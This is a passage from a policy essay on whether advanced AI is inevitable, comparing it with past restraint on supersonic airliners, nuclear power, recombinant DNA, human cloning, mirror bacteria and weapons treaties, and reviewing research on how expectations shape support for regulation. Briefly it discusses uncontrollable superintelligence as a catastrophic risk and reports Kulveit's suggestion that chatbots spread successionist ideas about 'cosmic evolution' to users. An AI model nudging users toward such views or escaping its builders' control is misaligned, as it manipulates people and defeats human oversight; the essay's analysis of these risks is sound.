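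The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace it with graded precautions. Experiments that looked riskier required better-sealed laboratories, and many also required bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of America's biological research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. No accident followed, and researchers found that the weakened bacteria were harder to make dangerous than they had feared. The agency began relaxing the rules in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments.

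Scientists imposed this decision on themselves. Cost had little to do with it, because the industry barely existed, and the agency's rules bound only people it funded. Public opposition mostly came afterwards. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel then let the work go ahead with some extra precautions.

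Grace is right that researchers paused and then accepted restrictions, but the case is better evidence for redirecting a technology than for slowing one. Human insulin from engineered bacteria won approval in 1982, only nine years after the first experiment. The scientists also gave up very little, because they all had other experiments to do in the meantime and no rival was about to make a fortune from the postponed ones.

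### Cloning people and editing their genes

In 1971 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted in *The Atlantic* that the first human clone would most likely appear within twenty to fifty years. The announcement in 1997 of Dolly, a cloned sheep, made his prediction seem about right. That year the biologist Lee Silver argued in *Remaking Eden* that the global market would bring cloning and genetic enhancement whether people liked it or not. In 2001 Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist who wanted to clone a baby, said the genie was out of the bottle. The fifty years Watson allowed ended in 2021, and nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

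Governments reacted quickly to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. A 1997 Council of Europe convention banned genetic changes that children would inherit, and a protocol added a ban on human cloning in 1998. Many countries also passed national laws. The United States has no federal ban on cloning a person, but several states do, and the Food and Drug Administration says no one may try it without its permission. Since 2015, Congress has also barred the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on the subject in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited such pregnancies and none clearly allowed them.

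Grace uses human genetic engineering as an example of countries holding back "without explicit coordination", even though the technology might make them more competitive. This is too strong, because the European treaty is explicit coordination, but the United States, China and Britain held back without ever joining it. The competitive advantage is also doubtful, since a government would have to wait at least twenty years for an edited child to grow up and be useful to it.

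The bans have not always held. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. Other scientists condemned the work as reckless, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. One man with a small team could break a worldwide prohibition, but his punishment and disgrace seem to have discouraged others.

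Some companies now want to proceed with embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose investors include Sam Altman, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics has a similar aim. Also in 2025, several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

Law and public disgust explain much of the refusal to clone or genetically engineer children, but technical difficulty and limited medical need also contributed. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor with that failure rate in women could not stay in business for long. Most couples who risk passing on a disease can avoid it by having a clinic test their embryos. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. The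 technical obstacles have since shrunk. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, and owners pay around $50,000 for a clone of a dead dog. Without the bans, somebody would probably have offered cloning to grieving parents. The refusal did not extend to other uses of these techniques, such as cloning farm animals and gene therapy that affects only the patient.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are relevant here because scientists are trying to prevent their creation before anyone knows how to make them. Unlike the other cases, they are not evidence that a supposedly inevitable technology can be stopped, slowed or redirected, because before 2024 hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had heard of them, let alone called them inevitable.

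Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of them. Proteins are made from "left-handed" building blocks, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. The immune system and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both.

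In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody might be able to stop it spreading. They asked laboratories not to build one and funders not to pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and gave the project up.

The group thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so we can't tell from two years without one whether the refusal will hold. The scientists have also had to give up little so far. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living cell, and the scientists did not object to that. They have found it harder to agree on which earlier steps to give up. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would be useful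 for making drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

### Unprofitable, or only postponed?

People may only give up technologies that weren't worth having, which would explain the supersonic airliner quite well. To try to rule out this explanation, Grace's colleagues at the research group AI Impacts limited their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group concedes that this is hard to establish. Its biggest doubt, given in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is that a technology can be worth billions to society without being worth much to anyone who could build it. More nuclear power would have meant cleaner air, for instance, but a utility can't charge people for cleaner air.

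Zwentendorf is the best reply, because Austria had already paid for the plant. In the American estimates that Heninger cites, electricity from an existing reactor costs about $29 per megawatt-hour, and electricity from new coal plants at least $65. If Zwentendorf had run 70% of the time at its full 732 megawatts, it would have produced about 4.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so the annual saving over coal would have been roughly:

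4.5 million × ($65 − $29) = $162 million

The figure is only a rough guide because it uses recent American prices, but it would have to be wildly wrong for the reactor to have been worthless. Germany gave up working reactors too. One study that Heninger cites estimated that closing about half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved $0.2 billion a year on nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. Germany may have made a mistake, but it clearly didn't give up its reactors because they were useless.

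Restraint can also make a technology unprofitable. Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. Suppose the cost of reactors had fallen by 20% each time total capacity doubled. The lowest official forecast for 2000 was 825 gigawatts, about three doublings above the 99 gigawatts America had, so reactors would have cost about half as much (0.8³). Heninger's own data make this less certain, since reactors have become more expensive in most countries since 1970, with South Korea as the exception. The supersonic airliner would also have had more customers if it had been allowed to fly at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles. Profit depends partly on the law, so a sceptic can't always treat "it didn't pay" and "people stopped it" as rival explanations.

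Grace applies this to AI, arguing that a machine that would probably destroy the people who switched it on would be worth nothing to them, so they would have no economic incentive to build it. But as in the game between two states, this restrains only builders who see the danger.

The other half of the objection is that these technologies were merely postponed. Some were, and the new ventures in supersonic flight and embryo editing show that a refusal can weaken over time. But a delay is a failure only for people who wanted to stop the technology permanently. The American ban on sonic booms over land lasted 52 years, and engineers used part of that time to design quieter aircraft. The refusal to clone people has lasted almost thirty years, and biologists have used the time to develop more precise ways of editing genes.

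AI has also been postponed before. Maas mentions that in the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. But that delay came from disappointment, and it gave nobody a reason to prepare for a time when the machines would work.

### How AI compares

The table compares AI with the five cases on four features that affect how easily people can hold a technology back. "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems. The entries are rough judgements.

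| | Profit for the builder | Visibility | Possible builders | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Poor | Very high | A few aircraft makers | Very hard |
| Nuclear power | Uncertain | Very high | A few suppliers, many utilities | Hard |
| Recombinant DNA | None at first, large later | Low | Hundreds of laboratories | Easy for a trained biologist |
| Human cloning and gene editing | Small so far | Low until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Moderate |
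| Mirror bacteria | Small | Low | A few laboratories | Very hard to make, but would copy themselves |
| Frontier AI | Large | High for data centres, low for what happens inside | A few leaders, with others close behind | Hard to train, trivial to copy |

Profit is the biggest difference. AI Impacts expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than reactor builders could. Maas adds that people have found it easier to abandon a technology when its development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way. That describes mirror bacteria, but AI companies sell each model while they develop the next. Maas also thinks restraint is easier when a single institution controls the work or the public dislikes it, and in 2022 he judged that AI had less centralized control and less public opposition.

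AI is harder to monitor than nuclear power but easier to monitor than gene editing. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant without the neighbours noticing, as AI Impacts points out. Inspectors would have to go inside a large data centre to learn what it was doing. He Jiankui's gene editing could not have been seen by satellite, and he kept it secret until after the twins were born.

What most favours restraint in AI is the small number of leading developers. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments depended on the cooperation of hundreds of laboratories, whereas far fewer companies can train a frontier model. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop its spread. A model that nobody has trained yet is like mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, but once a model's weights are public,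 anyone can copy them.

A refusal of superintelligence might also have to be stricter than any of these. As AI Impacts says, two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. The ban on heritable gene editing is a success by most standards, despite three known births. But if a single superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that let three through would be a failure. This concern applies less to slowing or steering AI, because most AI systems do limited harm when they go wrong, and graded precautions like those from Asilomar can reduce that harm even if some developers ignore them.

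The airliner and AI also differ in who pays for them. In 1971 Congress could end the American airliner project by withholding money. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a legislature that wanted to stop them would have to ban some of what they do.

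## Weapons that rival states agreed to limit

Rival states have agreed to limit weapons many times, even though a country that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps may lose a war. That is a greater risk than losing some exports by giving up supersonic airliners, and it is why people who call AI unstoppable so often point to military rivalry. Some of the limits have lasted for decades, while others collapsed once somebody wanted the weapon badly enough.

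### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 countries had the bomb. In 2026 nine countries have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

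Kennedy added the words "unless we are successful", so the lower number doesn't refute his forecast. But the lower number is evidence against the idea that countries will build any powerful weapon once they know how. Between 1964 and 1967 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public sources, and experts found their design credible. About thirty countries have at some point looked into building nuclear weapons, and most of them stopped; South Africa took apart the six bombs it had built.

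The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. They gained access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

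The inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency, weigh nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with each country's records. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium goes missing. Either amount is roughly enough for one bomb. For material that could be used in a bomb almost at once, they aim to notice within a month. The system failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme until its defeat in 1991, because inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Since 1997 many countries have agreed to let inspectors look more widely.

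American alliances and pressure also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had less reason to build a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. In the 1970s the United States discovered that South Korea and Taiwan were working towards one and threatened to withdraw its support, and both backed down. Taiwan had to back down again in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists passed information to the CIA.

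The treaty's own effect is hard to judge, because the countries most willing to sign were those that had already decided against the bomb. It probably mattered most by strengthening the other influences. Inspections gave neighbours some reassurance, and violations gave the great powers grounds to apply pressure.

The treaty also did less to overcome rivalry than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it because each wanted to keep the bomb away from other countries, including its own allies. Neither had to give up any warheads, and their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. A treaty that let the first builders of superintelligence keep it would do little to help anyone who fears losing control of it, because that danger begins with the first system.

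The treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language about Iran's nuclear ambitions that Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. That is mildly reassuring, and members still expressed general support for the treaty. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds wider divisions over disarmament, peaceful uses of nuclear energy and the spread of weapons.

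The attacks may do more damage than the missing document. A government could conclude that admitting inspectors did not protect Iran, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it tested a bomb. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Pressure helped limit the number of nuclear states, but too much of it can make governments feel a greater need for a bomb.

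### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers had argued that germs were slow, unpredictable weapons, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

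The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drugs and vaccines business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on infected meat.

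Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed for the American renunciation, considered the story about meat plausible for years. When he reached the city in 1992, his team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

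A ban that nobody can verify mainly restrains countries that already wanted to comply. The United States kept to the Biological Weapons Convention and lost little by it, since it had already given up the weapons for its own reasons and could still deter an attack. The convention may also have made biological weapons more shameful, and no government now openly defends having them. But the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale for almost two decades. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, inspections in the United States might have helped by removing that excuse.

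Defectors can expose a secret programme, but they may take too long. Suppose, to invent a number, that somebody has a 5% chance each year of exposing one. Over the sixteen years from 1973 to Pasechnik's defection in 1989, the chance of exposure would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

A secret AI project might need only two years, which would leave a 10% chance of catching it. In the game between two states, that chance had to be above one third, which over two years requires an annual chance of more than 18%. So a treaty on superintelligence would need much faster detection than defectors have provided.

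From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to it. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The objection was partly self-interested, but cheating really is hard to detect, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

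### Blinding lasers

By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes from two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was about to buy a laser weapon of its own. That October, states agreed on a protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled its weapon the same month.

The ban on blinding lasers is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, dazzle people temporarily or damage an enemy's sensors, even if those lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. No inspectors check compliance, yet more than 100 states have joined. As far as anyone knows, no army has used blinding lasers on a large scale, although pilots have occasionally reported laser eye injuries.

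A less flattering explanation for this record is that blinding lasers were never very useful, since an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him. But governments had developed these weapons and at least one company was trying to sell them, so the protocol probably had some effect. Blindness also frightened people more than most injuries, and no government wanted thousands of blinded veterans.

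### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, an international peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or similar new inventions. William Crozier, an American army captain, had argued for the time limit on the grounds that balloons were then too inaccurate to be much use, but a later machine might hit its targets and shorten a war.

The ban had expired by the time a second conference met in 1907. By then the Wright brothers had flown and Germany was developing airships. Britain and the United States were willing to renew the ban, but France, Germany and Russia were not. The new version also stopped applying in any war that involved a country that had not agreed to it. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman forces in Libya, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities.

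The 1899 conference also banned bullets that expand inside the body, and armies have mostly obeyed that rule because ordinary bullets are nearly as effective. The conference's ban on shells filled with poison gas lasted until the First World War. When Germany attacked with chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, it released the gas from cylinders, and those who justified the attack argued that the ban covered only shells. None of these bans had inspectors, so whether armies obeyed them probably depended more on what they stood to gain by breaking them.

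### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the text is binding until the drafting ends.

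*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened overnight. The account is detailed but partisan, since Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

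Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules, but campaigners count 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

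The consensus rule is only part of the explanation, because the ban on blinding lasers passed under the same rule. The United States had opposed that ban for years and then changed its mind. The major powers will be harder to persuade this time because their armies want autonomous weapons. For example, a drone that can pick its own target keeps working after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

The states that want a binding treaty could write one without Russia or the United States, as other states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty led many countries to destroy their mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave it. Mines had become more valuable to them after Russia invaded Ukraine.

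States may also be running out of time to act early. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast. Activists told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already present in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. If both accounts are right, two more years of drafting would leave a few armies with working weapons and many others trying to catch up.

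A ban would also be difficult to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may differ only in its software from one that doesn't, and a soldier could change the software after the inspectors left. Rules about what kinds of target a weapon may attack would be a little easier to enforce, since investigators can often work out afterwards what it hit.

### What makes an arms limit last

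Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who study military technology, reviewed many more cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argue that a limit is more likely to succeed when states want it and when it is practical. States are more likely to want a limit on a weapon that seems horrible and not very useful. A practical limit is clear, can be verified, and does not need too many countries to cooperate. The cases here mostly fit this account, though it is easy to find a pattern in a handful of cases once we know how they ended.

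Military value seems to matter most in whether rival states agree to limit a weapon. Armies use AI to analyse intelligence, plan supplies and find weaknesses in enemy computers, and none of the major powers is likely to give up all of these uses. Superintelligence that its builders can't control is more like a plague that might spread back to the country that released it. Nixon's advisers also worried about showing other countries how to make a cheap weapon, and that worry applies strongly to AI because thieves can copy a finished model. But Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons that the Americans thought nearly useless. A limit on superintelligence will likewise be fragile if only one side thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable.

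Rivals can more easily agree to limit uses of AI that neither wants. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify compliance, but the agreement may last, as the ban on blinding lasers has, because neither country gives up much.

AI only partly meets the condition of verification. Inspectors can count chips, much as they weigh uranium. But the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and changes slowly, while developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 a decade from now.

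In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also help an enemy attack the inspected country. An inspector in a data centre might learn how to steal its models or where to bomb it. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, governments will probably take this worry more seriously. Engineers could reduce the risk with devices that report how much computing a chip has done without revealing what it was for.

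Superintelligence does meet the timing condition, because no army depends on it yet. Autonomous weapons met it ten years ago and barely do now. But timing alone doesn't determine whether a ban works. The ban on bombing from balloons came early and failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 came decades after armies had used gas and built up huge stocks, yet its members have since destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they declared, with inspectors watching. That success is incomplete, because Syria's government used sarin and chlorine on its own people even after it joined.

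Of the conditions that help states agree on limits, AI best meets the one of having few suppliers. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, and within a few years the main exporters of nuclear equipment had agreed on common rules for sales. The most advanced AI chips come from even fewer places. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A few governments could therefore limit the supply of new chips without a worldwide treaty.

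This advantage may not last. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China is now spending heavily to make advanced chips without foreign machines. If it succeeds, the countries that control the supply today will have much less to offer in exchange for inspections. That gives them a reason to negotiate while China still needs their machines.

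## Whether people who think AI is inevitable support less regulation

Governments are more likely to bargain over chips or pass laws on AI if their voters want them to. So the inevitability claim could make governments less likely to act even if it is a bad argument, because people who believe it may stop asking for laws.

Believing that superintelligence is inevitable could reduce support for regulation in two ways. People might become resigned, still disliking superintelligence but seeing no point in trying to prevent it. Or they might rationalise, coming to like it more or object to it less because it seems certain. The belief could also increase support for regulation, just as people who are sure a flood is coming tend to want higher flood walls. Psychologists have tested rationalisation in several experiments, but these concerned elections, tuition fees and smoking bans rather than AI.

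### Elections and tuition fees

People tend to prefer the outcomes they expect. Before the 1980 American election, the correlation between which candidate people expected to win and which they preferred was about 0.5. Because people also expect what they hope for, this correlation doesn't show that expecting a result makes them like it. To test that, researchers have to change what people expect and see whether their preferences change too.

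*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports an experiment run in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The researchers gave 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore to a win by the same margin for George W. Bush. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans rated a Gore presidency higher when it seemed more likely, and a Bush presidency lower when it seemed less likely. Democrats shifted in the same way, though the rise in their ratings of a Bush presidency fell just short of statistical significance. Independents and undecided voters showed no clear shift.

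A likely winner is also popular, so these partisans may simply have been following the crowd. In a second study, Kay and his colleagues therefore told 203 Stanford students that the trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a very large change, even an increase, as more desirable the more likely it was, but likelihood made no difference to their ratings of a small change. They still much preferred a cut to an increase, so the effect weakened their objections but did not reverse them.

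If people respond to AI in the same way, making superintelligence seem more likely would reduce opposition mainly among those who expect it to affect them. But Kay and colleagues measured only how desirable people found an outcome. Just as a Democrat who comes to like Bush slightly more will usually still vote for Gore, someone who comes to dislike superintelligence slightly less may still want a law against it.

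### Certain and nearly certain

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) found that a small doubt about whether a restriction will take effect can change how people respond to it. The study asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. One group read only that experts thought lower limits would be safer. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. A third read that the change would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

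Students who thought the change was certain liked lower speed limits more than the first group did, and students who thought it was only probable liked them less. Frequent drivers accounted for the difference. Psychologists call the negative response reactance, which means valuing a freedom more because somebody threatens it.

In the second experiment, 258 American adults answered questions about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who read that an American ban was certain said using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that officials had only a small chance of rejecting the ban said using a phone while driving mattered more to them. News of a ban in India had neither effect, so the readers weren't simply inferring that a government must have good reasons for a ban.

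These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. An 80% chance of a large fee rise made students object to it less, while a very probable ban made drivers object more. Most people who call AI inevitable probably mean that it is very likely, so the 2002 paper suggests that they will object to AI less, and the 2012 paper suggests that they will object more. The results may differ because a ban takes away a freedom while a fee rise only costs money, but superintelligence could feel like either. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise a change they found abhorrent, such as the government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Many people may find the idea of machines replacing humanity just as abhorrent.

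The findings are also open to doubt. The speed-limit study had about 25 people in each group, which gave it only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, an experiment with about 110 people, compulsory versions of an environmental scheme did not produce significantly more reactance than a voluntary one.

Research on rationalisation also draws on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes to escape the discomfort of inconsistency. A team led by the psychologist David Vaidis recently failed to replicate a classic dissonance experiment, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses what to conclude from that. The participants in that experiment wrote an essay against their own opinion, whereas the research on rationalisation studies people awaiting an event they can't control.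 The failure therefore weakens the background theory more than it weakens the rationalisation findings.

### After a change takes effect

Kristin Laurin later studied real changes, in three field studies published as *Inaugurating Rationalization*. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that people in San Francisco surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than those surveyed just before. In Ontario, after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios took effect, smokers gave lower estimates of how much of their past smoking they had done in those places, as if to persuade themselves that they had lost little.

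The third study followed Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. Their attitudes to his presidency improved within three days of the ceremony, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly that day.

The closest later test is by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm. They analysed surveys about smoking bans, seat-belt laws and speed limits, then ran experiments in Britain and Germany, according to Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). They told half the participants that a measure, such as a tax on meat, was about to begin, and the other half that it had been in place for a year. People objected much more to measures that had not started yet. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies* reports survey data on 49,674 people and 4,629 participants in six experiments, which makes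 the research far larger than the earlier studies.

Granulo and his colleagues attribute the change to a shift in attention rather than to self-deception. Before a smoking ban, people think about what they will lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. When the researchers pointed out the social benefits in advance, people objected less.

These studies are mostly about laws, so they apply most directly to regulating AI. A law that restricts AI will probably meet the most resistance shortly before it takes effect, and that resistance may fade if the government can hold out until then. This would be true even if the law took away products people enjoyed.

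It is less clear that people would also get used to superintelligence. AI is arriving gradually, with no equivalent of an inauguration day. The explanation based on attention may even predict that opposition to AI will grow, if people pay more attention to social effects once a change has arrived. Smoking bans have personal costs and social benefits, but many people expect personal benefits and social costs from AI. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 37% of Americans expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse. Only 17% expected mainly good effects on the economy, while 41% expected mainly bad ones.

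### Kulveit's explanation of successionism

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks rationalisation helps successionism spread. His 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* starts from the distress that AI causes. People who build it want to think of themselves as good, but most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Other people dread extinction, or feel sad that machines will make their skills and achievements matter less. Many also fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and have learned to expect new technology to make life better.

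Kulveit argues that successionism relieves all of this at once, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. He adds that chatbots may spread softer versions of the idea when they talk to users about partnership or "cosmic evolution".

The hypothesis is plausible, but it could explain almost anything. Kulveit says people can also relieve the distress by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. So the hypothesis would explain a worried engineer becoming a successionist or deciding not to worry. A critic could just as easily say that people believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret. Some successionists may also never have felt any distress. Sutton, for example, talks about succession with pride and gives little sign of having feared it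 first.

Researchers could check one of the hypothesis's claims, that the distress is strongest among people socially close to AI development and grows as advanced AI gets nearer. They could survey new employees of AI companies before their first day and again a year later. If successionism grew after people joined, and grew most among those who had reported the most distress, that would give Kulveit some support. If the successionists already held the view before joining, the companies may simply attract them.

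An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could give one group a vivid account of the dangers of AI and another a neutral article about it, then ask both to read the same essay in praise of a machine successor. Kulveit's hypothesis predicts that the frightened group will like the essay more. A third group could read the frightening account and some practical ways to reduce the danger. If successionism is attractive because it brings relief, this group should need it less. Kulveit also hopes that people who understand this process will be harder to persuade, which researchers could test by explaining the process to some readers before they see the essay.

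### What people expect and what they want

Surveys show that many people both expect advanced AI and want to restrain it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It found that 75% expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, which can match skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, while only 5% wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible.

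Many of the same people must have given both answers. If 75% expect expert-level AI and 73% want heavy regulation, the share who do both is at least:

75 + 73 − 100 = 48%

At least about half of American adults both expect expert-level AI and want governments to regulate it heavily, so people can expect AI and still support regulation.

The totals don't show whether people who expect expert-level AI support heavy regulation less than other people, more, or equally, because they fit very different levels of support. If everyone who doubted that such AI was coming, or was unsure, wanted heavy regulation, then 48 of the 75 who expected it also wanted regulation, or 64%. If none of the doubtful or unsure people wanted regulation, the figure among those who expected AI would be 73 of 75, or 97%.

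Bryson Gillette gives a better clue because it grouped people by how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among those who knew most, 86% expected expert-level AI and 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 59% and 54% of those who knew least. Those who knew most were also more likely to support strong regulation, and 79% of them thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. If expecting AI made people complacent, we would see the opposite, although knowledge may separately lead people both to expect AI and to worry about it.

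People who called themselves advanced or expert in AI were less likely than average to expect superhuman AI, at 59%, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, so low expectations again went with less caution. This may be because many of them work in technology or use AI every day, and their views on regulation may depend more on their jobs than on their forecasts.

This survey warrants some caution because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the questionnaire described the controversy before asking people what they thought. Some respondents may also have agreed with whatever policy they were offered. Among those who knew least about AI, 39% supported unrestricted development, though heavy regulation was that group's most popular option.

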